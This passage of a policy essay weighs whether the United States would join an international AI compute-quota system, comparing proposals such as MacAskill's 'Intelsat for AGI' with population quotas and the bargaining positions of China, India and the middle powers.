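The UN, China and India can each offer to share AI without American permission. A compute quota needs American agreement, because most of the chips are in the United States. The American government would agree only if it expected to do better inside the system than outside it:

value of its quota + added safety + shared technology > value of its lead − risks of a race

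Added safety is the protection that the IOCCR would provide, and shared technology is whatever other members invent with AI and have to disclose. The dangers of a race appear only on the right side, so that they aren't counted twice. Added safety could be negative if American officials expected China to cheat or the IOCCR's leaders to abuse their power.

### One case in which it joins and one in which it refuses

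Nobody can measure these values, so the numbers in the table are invented. The assumption in both cases is that a race may end in disaster, such as a major war or loss of control over AI, and that the United States would lose 300 points if it did. The cases differ only in how likely American leaders think a disaster is.

| | Joins | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Value of its quota | 30 | 30 |
| Added safety | 10 | 10 |
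| Shared technology | 15 | 15 |
| Total inside | 55 | 55 |
| Value of its lead | 100 | 100 |
| Risks of a race | 20% × 300 = 60 | 5% × 300 = 15 |
| Total outside | 40 | 85 |

The totals are equal when the chance of disaster is 15%. A more generous quota would lower that threshold. With a quota worth 60 points, the United States would do better inside the deal if it put the chance of disaster above 5%. That is a reason to move slowly from present holdings to target shares, but the extra compute for the United States would come at the expense of countries like India and Nigeria, which must also prefer the deal to no deal.

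### What a race might cost

MSADS argues that the United States has far more to lose by racing than by cooperating, largely because of nuclear weapons. In its example, the United States comes to dominate AI and won't show other countries how it uses its compute. Russian leaders fear that American AI will make their nuclear forces vulnerable, or that the United States will lose control of it. They test American intentions with small provocations, then fire conventional missiles at AI facilities, and finally consider limited nuclear strikes before the American lead becomes permanent. MSADS argues that American missile defences probably couldn't reliably stop even a handful of long-range missiles.

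Each step is possible, but Russia would risk its own destruction at several of them, and the author gives no probability for the whole sequence. The author also expects that a state with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the work people do, would need more than three to five years to gain a decisive military advantage. That delay would give Russia less reason to panic and make the American lead less valuable in the short run, so it would lower both terms on the right of the inequality.

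### Agreeing before anyone has won

The author argues that states will bargain more fairly while they are unsure who will win, because any of them might lose. A clear winner would cooperate only on terms that suited it.

The researcher Eric Drexler gives some numbers, in *Coercive Cooperation*, that make this argument easier to test. If two powers cooperate, each gains 95 points. If one dominates, it gains 100 and the other loses 100. In a race with a clear winner, a state whose chance of winning is *p* can therefore expect

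100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 100

This is more than 95 only if *p* is above 97.5%, so even a strong favourite should cooperate.

That result depends heavily on valuing cooperation at 95 points. Drexler assumes that advanced AI will make everyone so rich that domination adds little, and concedes that this may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". His kind of cooperation also lets the great powers keep their autonomy and turn their arms industries towards defence, and it doesn't require the United States to give up most of its compute. If a quota system were worth only 60 points to the United States, it would refuse once it was more than 80% sure of winning. With 72% of the world's AI compute and a rising share, American officials may already be that confident.

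Overconfidence could also prevent an early deal. If the American and Chinese governments each put their own chance of winning at 85%, both will refuse, though they can't both be right. Waiting is still riskier for everyone else. METR found that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If that continues, American confidence could grow faster than diplomats can write a treaty.

### Pressure from weaker states

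If the United States won't join willingly, other states could make refusal more damaging to it. Drexler calls this coercive cooperation, which means pressing a rival into an arrangement that benefits both sides. The pressure is meant to overcome the rival's ignorance, bureaucratic habits and distrust, rather than to extract a concession as ordinary coercion does.

*Coercive Cooperation* favours warnings over threats, a distinction Drexler takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A state gives a warning when it says it will do something it would do anyway, such as defend its own territory. If it promises a nuclear strike in response to an attack on its ally, it is making a threat, which other states may doubt because carrying it out could be disastrous for the state itself. In an AI arms race, a warning would mostly describe dangers that both sides already face.

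MSADS goes much further. The author wants France, Britain and other European states to announce in advance, in deliberately vague terms, what kinds of AI development would make them intervene. As under MAIM, missile strikes on data centres would be the last resort. The author calls these announcements warnings, but announcing a possible missile strike is closer to Schelling's idea of a threat. A strike would expose France to American retaliation, so American leaders might not believe France would carry it out. The author replies that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. But Russia had already invaded Ukraine, whereas France would be attacking an ally.

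Pressure makes staying outside less attractive, but it may also make agreement harder, because it gives American officials less reason to trust an organisation in which France would help control the off-switches. The author is least sure about trying to change public opinion in other countries, because people could see it as foreign interference and become more hostile to cooperation. The author also thinks France is unlikely to act until AI has automated much of AI research, which would leave less time to avoid a crisis. The author is unsure whether the approach as a whole would do more good than harm.

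### The case for a democratic lead

Many American analysts would value the lead much more highly. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Egan (2025) argues that the most advanced AI training should stay in the United States and its closest allies, while partners elsewhere get less powerful compute. Egan thinks the main supplier can shape the rules for using AI.

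Egan compares this influence to American power over the dollar-based financial system, which helped the United States cut Iranian banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging network in 2012. China could use a similar position against others. After the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 Peace Prize to a Chinese dissident, China restricted imports of Norwegian salmon, and Norway's share of the Chinese market fell from about 90% to under 30% by 2013. These examples support keeping China from becoming the main supplier. But the Iranian case is also a good reason for countries outside the American alliance system to want a guaranteed quota.

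Safety is central to the argument of *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). It argues that a clear democratic lead would put democracies under less pressure to cut corners, and that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, as the Soviet Union did before the Chernobyl disaster. It also shares MSADS's concern that automation makes rulers less dependent on their citizens, which could make authoritarian governments harder to remove.

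MSADS argues that a large lead is dangerous because it frightens rivals, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues see a lead as a source of safety because it buys time. Both views may be right, but for leads of different sizes. A lead of a few months could allow more careful testing without provoking a war. A lead large enough to disarm Russia would probably frighten Russian leaders no matter how carefully the United States tested its models.

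These arguments also suggest the objection that population quotas would strengthen authoritarian governments. On the earlier figures, the United States and the European Union together would fall from 77% of the world's compute to about 10%, and China would have four times as much as the United States. However, India would get nearly 18%, and other democracies such as Brazil and Indonesia would also gain. The objection is strongest where compute has military uses.

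Giving all countries a say in governing AI raises a related worry. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AI project, the figure was 31%. This is a reason for caution about global votes on how to control AI, but it is weak evidence about how governments would use computing time, partly because people who approve of a strong leader in a survey may not live under one.

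### MacAskill's compromise

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed an international project that the United States would find much easier to accept. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he calls it "Intelsat for AGI" after the satellite consortium.

Nine countries would found the project. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea are essential to chip production. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI, and members would need its approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training altogether above a thousandth of that level.

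| | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing, the same amount each | 5% |
| Countries in good standing, by population | 5% |
| On sale in stages to other countries and to companies | 23% |

To be in good standing, a country must not attack the project's members or train very large models without permission. In return, it would also get cheap access to some models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

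Votes would depend on equity, although companies would have no votes. The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The founders would together hold 67% of the votes, just enough to pass one without any other country, but no major decision could pass without the United States.

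The limits on American power may be weaker than they look. If companies bought all 23% on sale and those votes lapsed, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 68%. The only remaining limit would be the need for the other founders' consent, and the proposal's draft treaty omits that condition.

The project would also have safeguards that don't depend on votes. Half of its compute would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to off-switches. If the technology allowed it, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it.

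MacAskill accepts American dominance because he thinks his plan would be infeasible without it. The United States already leads, and he thinks the most likely alternative is American control without any foreign check. Under his plan, the United States would keep most of its lead and gain foreign money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. Other countries could therefore win its agreement with less pressure than MSADS would need. MacAskill admits that limiting the founders to a small group is unjust to most of the world's people. He calls the plan a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

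Forethought defends a small coalition by comparing how much each expansion multiplies the number of people represented. Going from one ruler to a system that represents 100 million people multiplies it by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. This comparison supports avoiding dictatorship much more than it supports excluding India.

The same note opposes tying votes to population, because advanced technology might let a country multiply its population with digital people or artificial wombs. A dynamic quota would have this weakness too unless its rules defined who counted as a person. But fixed votes could become badly out of proportion to population as countries grew or shrank. MacAskill would make the whole arrangement temporary and replace it with a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

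### What India and Nigeria would get

The table compares the plan with a quota based only on population. It assumes that the 184 UN members outside the founding group, with about 7.4 billion people, all qualify for the 10% of equity for countries in good standing. India's part would be

5% ÷ 184 + 5% × (1.46 billion ÷ 7.4 billion) ≈ 1.0%

| | Population | Equity under MacAskill's plan | Compute under a population quota |
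|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 million | 52% | 4.2% |
| India | 1.46 billion | 1.0% | 17.8% |
| Nigeria | 240 million | 0.2% | 2.9% |

The two percentages are shares of different things, since equity gives a country part of the profits and possibly some votes, while a quota gives it computing time. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, India's 1% would be about $10 billion, or $7 per person. That could be very useful, but Indian hospitals would still have to buy access to the models on the project's terms. However, if AGI became enormously profitable, even 1% could be worth more to India than a large quota that it couldn't yet use.

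India and Nigeria could buy more equity from the 23% on sale, but they would be bidding against some of the world's richest companies. A seat on the governing board would require more than 1% of the investment. Nigeria would be far below that, and India would barely qualify even if its free equity counted.

### China's bargaining position

China would get about 1% of the equity on the same assumptions, though it already has at least 10% of the world's AI compute. Even if it bought everything on sale, it would have about 24% and couldn't block a major decision alone. A population quota would offer it much more, but China would have to put its chips under the authority of a body whose largest sites might be in the United States.

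China could hold out against either deal for some time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that it generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States and has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014. They also cite estimates that its AI chip production in 2025 was only 1–4% of the American level, which is its main weakness. Chinese leaders have reason to wait if they expect to close that gap, but if they expect it to widen, an early agreement is more attractive, especially one that ends American export controls.

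In public, China has been more open to international rules than the United States. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China isn't opposed to oversight within a UN framework. In July, China launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

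This gives China allies in arguing for fair access. It doesn't show that China would let foreign inspectors monitor its own data centres, which a quota system would require. UN oversight could involve little more than reports and meetings.

### What the middle powers want

Countries such as France, Japan and Canada are too small to match the United States or China on their own. Abecassis and colleagues argue that such countries must either depend on foreign AI or avoid it and be weak. They propose instead that these countries build advanced models together, which would also give them something to bargain with.

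The group would have plenty of talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. It would have more trouble finding compute. The European Union's five planned "gigafactories" would have a combined total of at least 500,000 AI chips by 2027. Even if each chip were twice as fast as an H100, their combined capacity would be slightly less than the estimated capacity of Colossus 2 alone.

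A few middle powers have a stronger bargaining tool in the chip supply chain. Forethought suggests that they could threaten to withhold the machines needed to make advanced chips, or to supply China instead. Carrying this out would be painful for Dutch leaders, since the United States could retaliate, but the threat is much more believable than one of a missile strike.

However, these countries would gain little from a population quota. The eight founders other than the United States have about 5% of the world's people, but MacAskill's plan would let them buy 15% of the equity. They would probably use their influence to get a deal like his. India and Nigeria would gain far more from a population quota but have less control over what American chip companies need.

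MSADS also names a democratic alliance led by the United States as a second-best option if no broader agreement comes before AI largely automates AI research. Such an alliance would be easier to form than the IOCCR, but MSADS warns that it could make its members less willing to admit others and push China towards escalation.

### What the United States accepts now

In 2026 the American government has opposed international control of AI. In June a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, urged countries to seek "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, 2026). Later that month, President Trump told the UN that he totally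 rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

The government has nevertheless agreed to some cooperation with China. After a summit in Washington in late September, the two countries announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plans for a dialogue in Shenzhen on how the two countries could share testing methods and alert each other to serious incidents. Bessent also said they would keep competing.

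These steps fit the inequality well, because they reduce the risks of a race without requiring the United States to give up any chips. Some American companies want to go further. Roytburg reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council to start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then develop ways for governments to verify each other's promises. Verification would make a quota system more practical, but Amodei did not propose giving up American compute.

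A serious AI accident could raise American estimates of the danger much faster than pressure from Europe could. In the illustration above, the United States would switch from refusing to accepting only if its estimate of the chance of disaster rose from 5% to just over 15%. Even then, American officials might prefer a pause, or an alliance they controlled, to a quota that left them with 4% of the world's compute.
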